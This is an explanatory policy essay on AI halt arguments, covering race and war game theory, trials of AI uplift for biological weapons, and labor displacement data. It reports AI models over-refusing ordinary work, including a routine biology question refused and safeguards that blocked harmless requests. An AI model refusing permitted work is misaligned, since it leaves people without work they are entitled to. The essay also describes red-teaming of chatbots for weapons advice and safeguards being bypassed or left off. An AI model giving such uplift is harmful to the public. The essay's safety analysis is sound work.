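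AI could lead to war even if neither side gains a decisive lead. Military AI leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker power might let AI make launch decisions. Spies can count missiles but can't easily measure what a model can do, so both sides may expect to win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the United States and China could end up fighting over even without AI.

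There are good reasons to doubt that an AI race would lead to great-power war. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, though they note that the United States did risk it over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

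The fear of preventive attack depends on how fast AI advances, not on whether AI has aims of its own. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it arrived in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. People who dismiss sudden takeover because they expect AI to obey can therefore still worry about this kind of war, but people who dismiss sudden takeover because they expect slow progress have much less reason to.

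### A race between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose to halt or to race. For illustration, let a lone lead add 10 to a state's payoff, falling behind subtract 10, and war subtract 100. A mutual halt gives each state 0. War follows with probability w₁ if one state races alone and w₂ if both race. A state that halts alone falls behind but stays out of any war.

| | B halts | B races |
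|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −10, B: 10 − 100w₁ |
| **A races** | A: 10 − 100w₁, B: −10 | A: −100w₂, B: −100w₂ |

If B halts, A gets 0 by halting and 10 − 100w₁ by racing, so halting is better when w₁ exceeds 0.1. If B races, A gets −10 by halting and −100w₂ by racing, so halting is better when w₂ exceeds 0.1. The threshold is the value of the lead divided by the cost of war, so if war cost 1,000, any risk of war above 1 percent would favor halting. The table does not include any risk of AI escaping control.

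| Chance of war | Best reply to a halt | Best reply to racing | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 5%, w₂ = 5% | Race | Race | Both race, though both would prefer a mutual halt |
| w₁ = 20%, w₂ = 5% | Halt | Race | Each does what it expects the other to do |
| w₁ = 5%, w₂ = 20% | Race | Halt | One races and the other gives way |
| w₁ = 20%, w₂ = 20% | Halt | Halt | Both halt |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, the usual reason given for why a halt can't work. The second is a trust dilemma, which Katzke and Futerman think describes the real race. They give mutual cooperation 10 points and a mutual race 1. (Their table gives a state that cooperates alone 2 and its rival 0, which would make cooperation best in every case, so the two numbers seem to be swapped.) They also count the dangers of losing control and of losing democracy at home, but the risk of war alone is enough to create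 a trust dilemma if w₁ is high and w₂ is low. That is plausible, since a state that still hopes to win has less reason to attack than one that has been left behind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race, build a healthy lead, use part of it to work on safety and negotiate from strength. Rendall and his co-authors reply that he seems to assume China wouldn't attack first. In the game, that assumption means w₁ is small.

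The weakest assumption is that a state that halts alone avoids war. It might if a third country attacks the state still racing, but not if the halting state attacks. In that case its payoff falls to −10 − 100w₁, and halting alone beats racing only if w₂ exceeds w₁ by more than 0.1. If the state left behind is the most likely to start a war, this condition is never met, and the fear of war is a reason to halt together with a rival but not to halt alone.

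Halting also requires more trust in the rival if a state would take part in the war. With the second row's numbers, a state that would stay out of any war should halt if it sees at least a one in three chance that its rival will halt too, while a state that would take part needs to be about 71 percent confident of this.

### Whether war can replace loss of control in a published model

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, also concludes that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. Its argument rests on a different danger, losing control of a superintelligence. The key variable, C, is the cost of that loss of control, on a scale where winning the race safely is worth 1.

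In the model, two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each choose to race or pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control, in which case each state incurs a loss of C. If the winner paused, there is no risk of losing control. The loser of a race that ends safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 to 1.

If both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula it acts more like luck in which state gets to superintelligence first. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

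Take two equally strong states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance to 82 percent, but its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is below 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6. If the rival is racing, a state that pauses has only an 18 percent chance, and pausing pays only when C exceeds about 8.9. This gives three of the paper's four "worlds":

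- Below 1.6, both states race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to do what the other does, as in a trust dilemma.
- Above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does.

The fourth world occurs only when the gap between the Frontrunner and the Laggard is large. If the Frontrunner would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, then for C between about 1.4 and 3.6 the Frontrunner pauses while the Laggard races to catch up.

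War could apparently take the place of C, since it would also hurt both states, but two parts of the model would have to change. First, the 15 percent figure sets both the danger and the speed gained by skipping safety work, and a risk of war doesn't speed up anyone's research. Second, the timing is different. In the original, a state that pauses alone might still win and so prevent the catastrophe, but a war would come during the race, because somebody is racing, whoever was going to win.

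Suppose the speed advantage stays the same and there is a 15 percent chance of war whenever at least one state races. If K is the harm from war, racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.85 × 0.82 − 0.15K. That is less than the 0.5 a state gets by pausing too once K exceeds about 1.3, so a mutual halt holds if war would be somewhat worse than winning is good. But against a racing rival, racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15K and pausing about 0.155 − 0.15K. Racing is better however bad war would be, because pausing doesn't lower the chance of war when the rival races.

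As in the simpler game, the risk of war can therefore replace loss of control as a reason for a mutual halt, but it gives a state reason to halt alone only if a race between two states is more dangerous than one state racing alone.

The original model also assumes that a pausing state runs no risk and that, when both states pause, one of them still builds a safe superintelligence and takes the winner's advantage. In the case of war, such a pause would only postpone the problem, since the loser would have the same motive to attack later. A halt meant to prevent war needs an exit condition that deals with the winner's lead, such as joint development or proof that nuclear deterrents would survive.

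Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, polls and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries warned of catastrophic risks from AI, as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. These sources are fair evidence for C, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how likely Washington thinks Beijing is to bomb a data center.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on threats instead of a treaty. They expect states to disable any rival AI project that threatens them, either because the rival might lose control of its AI or because it might keep control and use the AI to dominate them. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Because states would have reason to disable even a perfectly controlled system, the argument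 does not depend on sudden takeover.

In the game, sabotage denies the racer the prize. Suppose rivals disable a lone racer's project 80 percent of the time, and each successful attack has a 1 percent chance of starting a war. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.01 × 100, or 1.2, which is better than halting. With a 5 percent chance of war it is worth −2, and the racer is deterred. Counting the cost of the wrecked project would strengthen the deterrent. So unless sabotage almost always works, its power to deter depends partly on the risk that it starts a war.

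Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, criticise the plan on these grounds. They add that developers may learn to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage. Missiles would then be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to stop a major project even now.

A treaty would let each side know in advance what it may build, whereas under MAIM a government has to guess which of its projects a rival will find intolerable. On this point, Barnett and Scher's ratings of the risk of war seem right.

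### Cheating, enforcement and existing models

A state that races in secret is less likely to be attacked, because a rival can't attack a project it doesn't know about. Suppose the rival would attack one in four of the projects it discovered. If it discovers 30 percent of secret projects, the chance of attack, w₁, is 7.5 percent and the state does better by cheating, but if it discovers 60 percent, w₁ rises to 15 percent and cheating is no longer worthwhile.

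Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification. They argue that a superintelligence project's energy use, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide, and that the project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. The second claim is weaker, because companies train commercial models on the same kinds of chips a military project would use. Inspectors could still count chips, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty proposes, until better algorithms made that useless. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, points to the nuclear treaty of the 1980s as evidence that rivals can agree, but nuclear weapons are easier to recognise than AI projects.

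Enforcing a halt could itself start a war, if one side wrongly accused the other of cheating and attacked. Giving a mutual halt a value of 0 leaves out this risk. If false alarms create a 5 percent chance of war, a mutual halt is worth −5, and halting is the best reply only if w₁ exceeds 15 percent. The halt is also worse for both sides than an open race if w₂ is below 5 percent. An agreement would therefore need to start with a slower response than an attack, such as inspections or sanctions, even though the delay would help a side that really was cheating.

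During a training halt, armies could also keep using the models they already have, including to automate decisions. That automation is one of the main ways AI could shorten a crisis, so reducing the danger requires limits on deployment. Suppose existing models also give the leader a military edge that raises its payoff by 4 and lowers the other side's by 4. The leader then halts if w₁ is above 0.06, while the state behind halts only if w₁ is above 0.14. Chinese leaders might reasonably ask for something in return for halting, such as access to chips.

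### What a model can show

These games refute the claim that racing is always in a state's interest, since halting is the better choice for some plausible payoffs. They can't show that the real payoffs favor halting. Nobody has measured w₁ or w₂, and history offers little help in estimating them because wars between nuclear powers have all been limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were losing the race regularly fought the leader, but players in a war game don't face the consequences of a real war.

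The models also treat each country as one rational person. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president facing an election may not choose what is best for the country over decades. They also note that real states move many times, that more than two may compete, and that the loser may go on to build its own superintelligence. Repeated moves could help a halt, because each side can watch the other for a few months before risking more, but additional competitors would probably make a halt harder.

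### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments had discussed AI at several summits by December 2026, but had not agreed to halt or even slow its development.

In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported plans for a formal dialogue in May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing. The Next Web noted that the two sides had not defined the "guardrails" they discussed there or signed any text.

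At their next summit, in Washington in September, they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks about risks and benefits. The official texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release.

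Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's vaguer account called for keeping AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observed. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

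These steps could still make war less likely. A hotline helps with false alarms, and human control of weapons gives leaders more time. If they work, they also weaken the case for a halt, because they lower w₁ and w₂ while requiring both sides to give up much less. But they do nothing about the fear that one side will gain a decisive lead, which is the danger a halt would address.

The two governments were still competing on that question. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent called American leadership the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle" AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates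 'AI For All'* (2026). In a trust dilemma, a public promise to race gives the other side a reason to race too. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

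## Experiments on whether AI helps people make biological weapons

A few individuals with a contagious pathogen might be able to kill as many people as a war between great powers, which needs at least one government. So far, very few people have had both the skill and the wish to carry out such an attack. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that AI will supply the skill. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his argument that many malicious but otherwise average people probably exist, and that if they all get an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it.

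Suppose that 200 people seriously attempt a biological attack in a decade, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 2 percent. If AI makes each of them ten times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to about 18 percent. Nobody knows the real figures. David Manheim, a researcher, told Transformer that there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to do it. If attacks are rare because few people are willing to carry them out, AI changes little, but if they are rare because few people have the skill, AI could change a great deal.

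### Three kinds of test

The best-known benchmark in this field is the nonprofit SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 hard troubleshooting questions with known answers. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of the test, novices using AI models scored 28 percent, and the latest models on their own scored 55 to 61 percent. The novices scored lower than the latest models partly because they used older ones, but probably also because they couldn't always tell a good answer from a bad one.

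In red-teaming, testers pose as attackers and see what they can get out of a model. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told The New York Times that a chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". The companies replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real harm. Red-teaming can't settle this disagreement, because it has no comparison group and the testers are usually experts.

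In a randomized trial, researchers assign some people by lottery to use AI and the rest to use only the internet, then compare the results. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, distinguishes uplift in knowledge from uplift in practical ability, which depends partly on tacit knowledge, the know-how gained through years of practice. Most trials have tested only knowledge, by asking for a written plan or answers on a computer. The table draws mainly on a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

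| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude 3, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plan | 2.53 times the score of the group without AI |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
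| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Work in a physical laboratory | No significant uplift |

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest trial in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous pathogen. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results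 didn't know which group each result came from.

The preregistered main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

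Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might also have reduced success. They estimated about an 85 percent chance that AI helped at all. These estimates deserve less weight than the main result because the pooled analysis wasn't part of the original plan.

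Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 percent would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it, so they overestimated both how often novices would succeed and how much the models would help. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, helped fund the trial, and each had a seat on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

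### Why the result doesn't rule out uplift

With only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, about 12 percent of the AI group would have finished instead of 6.6 percent. The researchers calculated that a trial of this size would detect an effect that large only about 36 percent of the time. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could change the main result.

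Even so, the trial's results make a tenfold uplift on a typical task very unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models. In the example of 200 attackers, a 1.4-fold uplift would raise the chance of a successful attack from 2 percent to 2.8 percent, and a 2.62-fold uplift would raise it to about 5 percent.

However, an attack takes many tasks. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that someone who must complete seven steps, each with a 50 percent chance, has less than a 1 percent chance overall, so any one attacker is very unlikely to succeed even with help on some of the steps. But improvements at each step also multiply. If AI made every step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance would rise from 0.8 percent to about 8 percent. AI probably wouldn't help equally with every step, since several depend on equipment, materials and manual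 skill.

The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, including getting materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. It therefore provides little evidence about whether a novice could do all of it. But a determined attacker would presumably put more effort into using AI than the participants did. The participants had only four hours of training in how to use it, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model an image of their work.

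Scientists at SecureBio think people rely too much on the difficulty of laboratory work to prevent misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. Novices may also be the wrong group to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they ask more precise questions and notice mistakes.

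### Evidence about newer models

SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed participants' 2025 conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that the models often gave wrong advice, so some people who seemed to fail for lack of skill had been following a bad plan. The 2026 models they tested no longer made several of these mistakes and handled vague questions better. A new trial could therefore find that AI helps novices more, though with better advice they might still get stuck at the next manual step.

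The newest published trial compares two AI models with each other, so it doesn't test whether AI helps people make biological weapons. Reflection, an AI developer, wanted to know how much risk it would add by releasing its model Beam when people could already use Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weights model. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people wrote plans with help from one model or the other, and the difference was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but the trial can't show that, since both might help. Judging each model against the last one anyone released is also a problem, because ten releases could each add little enough risk to pass and together add a lot.

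Reflection says its own trials in a physical laboratory are at an early stage. No such trial with 2026 models seems to have been published.

Trials will probably keep lagging behind models. A researcher who helped run the 2025 trial wrote in an account published by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and that companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way. He suggests running a trial about every six months and having companies tighten their safeguards if a result is bad. But he adds that this doesn't work for a release that nobody can reverse, such as open weights.

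### What the developers conclude

Without trials, developers have relied on their own judgement. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biology as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their safeguards that year because they could no longer rule out that their models could give such help.

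*CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's policy, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September Anthropic placed Fable 5.1 between the two thresholds, again with some uncertainty.

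These ratings don't contradict the 2025 trial, which used older models, but they rest on weaker evidence than a laboratory trial, and outsiders have checked little of it. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that Deloitte graded the written plans in Anthropic's 2025 trial, and finds no such trial at the six other developers it examined. In the September summary, Anthropic cites METR's outside testing to support its rating for AI research, but cites no outside tester for biology. Anthropic also sets the thresholds itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) updates the one for new weapons. The change may well be an improvement, but a government that tied a halt to CB-2 would let a company define the trigger.

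The threat that developers have actually seen comes from trained scientists. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that the company had blocked work that could have supported biological weapons. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reported that one scientist was planning research that could make a virus more dangerous, apparently for a military institution. Anthropic admits it couldn't always tell weapons work from vaccine research. It said its older models couldn't give skilled users much help, but newer ones can handle far more complex science.

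Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have a fairly limited net effect on today's risk, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. That could change as developers build models specifically for biological research.

### Whether narrower measures would be enough

A training halt would keep future models from giving attackers more help than present ones do. This would help if newer models bring more uplift, which the evidence suggests but hasn't shown. A halt wouldn't withdraw the models that Anthropic already rates at CB-1. A computation threshold would also miss small specialised models, which can do advanced design work in biology, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. A halt on general models would still make specialised tools harder for amateurs to use. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and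 Engage with Biological Tools?* that general models could pick suitable tools and partly operate them, though not reliably.

| Measure | How it would help | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt | Prevents more capable models | Existing or small specialised models already help enough |
| Access limits | Block dangerous requests | People can get equally good models without limits |
| Filtered training data | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model | Users can supply what is missing, or the model can work it out |
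| DNA synthesis screening | Stops dangerous orders, whichever model the buyer used | Some suppliers don't screen, or the checks miss AI-designed sequences |
| Ban on open weights | Keeps the developer's safeguards in place | Another country publishes similar weights, or thieves steal them |

**Access limits** can fail through simple mistakes. Anthropic ran contractor chats without its bioweapon filters for 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, about 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Limits also get in the way of ordinary science. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85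 percent because too many were harmless, but it still bars fields such as virology.

Open models make these limits on closed models much less effective. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a routine research question that Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. An expert graded the answers from two Chinese open-weights models at 85 percent, compared with 75 percent for Claude Opus 5. This was one question and one grader, but if open models are about as good as closed ones, limits on closed models mostly inconvenience honest users.

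**Filtering training data** has the advantage that the protection remains if the weights leak. Claude Opus 5 may be the closest real example. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi describes the model as weaker on the most worrying tasks partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and a model that can search the internet may find what its developers left out.

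**DNA synthesis screening** controls access to physical materials by having suppliers check what customers order and who they are. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening mandatory for federally funded research and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* praises the policy's independent tests and penalties, but notes that it doesn't cover private buyers, and urges Congress to merge two pending bills to cover every supplier. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but criticised its reach, and that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins warned that it doesn't cover every route to a dangerous pathogen.

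Many suppliers want stricter rules. Gammack, who heads a supplier, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies that skip the checks can win orders that responsible ones refuse. He also warns that AI may weaken the checks, because most compare an order with known threats. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful about other countries, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American rules.

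A ban on open weights would protect the other limits on models only if it covered the leading developers everywhere. An American ban wouldn't apply to the makers of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek, and open models are usually not far behind closed ones.

RAND argues that no single safeguard is enough and recommends several layers. If access limits, user monitoring and DNA screening each independently stopped 70 percent of attempts, 2.7 percent would get past all three. Publishing the model's weights would remove the first two safeguards, and 30 percent would get through.

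The case for a training halt therefore assumes both that a dangerous model's weights will get out, through publication or theft, regardless of the rules, and that screening and medical defences won't be ready when they do. If developers could keep the weights secure, they could prevent misuse without halting training, and if screening were ready, it would still be an obstacle to anyone who obtained the weights. If both assumptions are true, training is the last point at which anyone can intervene. Someone who accepts both has a good reason to support halting training near CB-2, at least by developers who can't protect their weights. The halt could end once every DNA supplier screens its orders and a laboratory trial has tested current models. Such trials could also be used to set the limit on uplift that the weapons clause in the Sanders–Casar bill needs.

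In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) hope that more than 80 percent of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030. That goal is realistic enough to make a short halt useful. But governments could pass laws requiring this screening without stopping any training, and it would be odd to accept the drawbacks of a halt before trying that.

### What a halt would cost defenders

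The same abilities help people who develop vaccines and treatments. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, largely as computing, model use and technical support, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The lab will work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing medicines faster, which would also help against natural pandemics. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher, used AI to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria, according to SFist.

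A training halt would let this work continue with existing models, so defenders would lose only the improvements from newer ones. A broad ban on deployment, like the one the civil society groups want, would deprive them of much more unless it exempted vetted laboratories. Better models would also help attackers sooner than defenders, because an attacker with a working design can skip the safety trials and mass production that a vaccine needs. A delay could therefore favor the defenders if governments use it to build factories and stockpiles.

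## Employment data and the argument from labor displacement

Job loss from AI is easier to study than the danger of someone using AI to cause a pandemic. Economists can check payroll records to see whether employers are already hiring fewer people, while estimates of the pandemic danger rest on trials and judgement because, as far as anyone knows, nobody has used AI to cause one.

Most people who cite jobs as a reason for a halt want time for workers, schools and governments to adapt, but others would permanently reject machines that could replace most human labor. Sanders's data center bill could fit either position. Under its U.S. Senate text, the halt would last until laws "prevent job displacement". If that means helping people into new work, the halt could end within years, but if it means that nobody may lose a job to AI, it could never end.

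Unions are also divided. Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers wants a pause, while Australia's union federation asks for licensing. The unions that signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration didn't commit to a halt of any length.

### Using job loss to win a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, argue that labor movements may be the best route to a ban on advanced AI. They start from a claim by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that safety work could backfire, because it prevents the accidents that might persuade the public to ban dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred think it would be wrong to let accidents happen for this purpose, and that it might not work, since a dangerous system could behave well until it was too late to stop it. They expect job loss to be a more dependable source of anger.

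Many people have to become angry at once. In a slow transition, some workers find new jobs, governments win over others with small concessions, and the rest blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose labor protections, taxes on AI and a basic income. Once enough people had lost their jobs or expected to, workers would demand a freeze on AI, which would also protect humanity from extinction.

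Without the fear of extinction, this plan makes no sense, because it would make workers poorer to win a ban whose only remaining purpose is to keep them from becoming poorer. A union that cares about its members should want the protections that the plan would delay.

Sterri and Skjelbred themselves call their strategy "ethically dubious". They also admit that mass unemployment could strengthen authoritarian movements and increase the number of skilled people willing to commit atrocities. Campaigners could hardly lead workers against automation after helping to cause it, so one group would have to speed it up while another organised the workers. The plan might collapse if the public found out. The argument gives a reason to expect that job loss could create support for a ban, but doesn't show that job loss justifies one.

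### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known evidence of job loss comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how many of a job's tasks a language model could help with or take over.

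Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed jobs is now about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025.

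Total employment among young workers fell by about 2 percent, not by a fifth. Of every 100 young workers at the start, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups, where employment shrank to about 51, while employment in the other groups grew from about 43 to about 47. Older workers show no comparable gap, and across all ages even the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors see no sign of widespread job loss.

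Employers mostly hired fewer beginners rather than dismissing people. The declines are concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, people hand whole tasks to AI. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment is flat or rising. Interest rates and the after-effects of the pandemic wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, so it is the study's best evidence that AI is part of the cause.

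But there are several reasons to think that 19 percent overstates AI's effect:

- **Education.** Exposed jobs usually need a degree. When the researchers account for this, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from about 18 to 9 percentage points. (The adjustment may also remove some of AI's real effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.)
- **Earlier trends.** Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Their relative position has fallen by about 30 points since mid-2020, of which about 13 only reversed the boom.
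- **The sample.** ADP's clients tend to be large firms. By 2024 a national survey showed a gap of about 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data, although the two agree closely on finance, information and professional services.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the employment decline among young workers in AI-exposed jobs has deepened, with faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34. It notes that factors other than AI probably caused the declines before 2024.

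### Remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think remote work explains more of the fall in junior hiring than AI does. Beginners need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home has a reason to prefer people who already know the job. The occupations that shifted to remote work are largely the ones exposed to AI. Rankings of occupations by remote work and by AI exposure have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

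Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they looked at exposure to AI or remote work alone, each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of hires in high-exposure occupations relative to low-exposure ones. When they put both in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that about one in 20 new financial analyst hires has shifted from junior to senior, relative to construction carpenters.

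Brynjolfsson and his co-authors followed the same method as closely as their data allowed, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. Exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, help separate the two causes. Young workers' employment declined in those jobs too, though banks had other reasons to hire fewer tellers.

Remote work seems to explain the early part of the decline in junior hiring better than AI does, because of the timing. The economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. But he also thinks remote work broke office jobs into pieces that machines could handle. If he is right, some of what looks like an effect of remote work may be an effect of AI that remote work made possible.

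Lambert and Schindler don't rule out strong effects of AI, and their data measure only how firms choose between junior and senior hires. Their result matters to the argument for a halt because managers can fix the problem of remote work by bringing beginners into the office more often. Lambert and Schindler see this as grounds for optimism, and write that more dramatic remedies would be needed if AI were the main cause.

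### Unemployment and evidence from other countries

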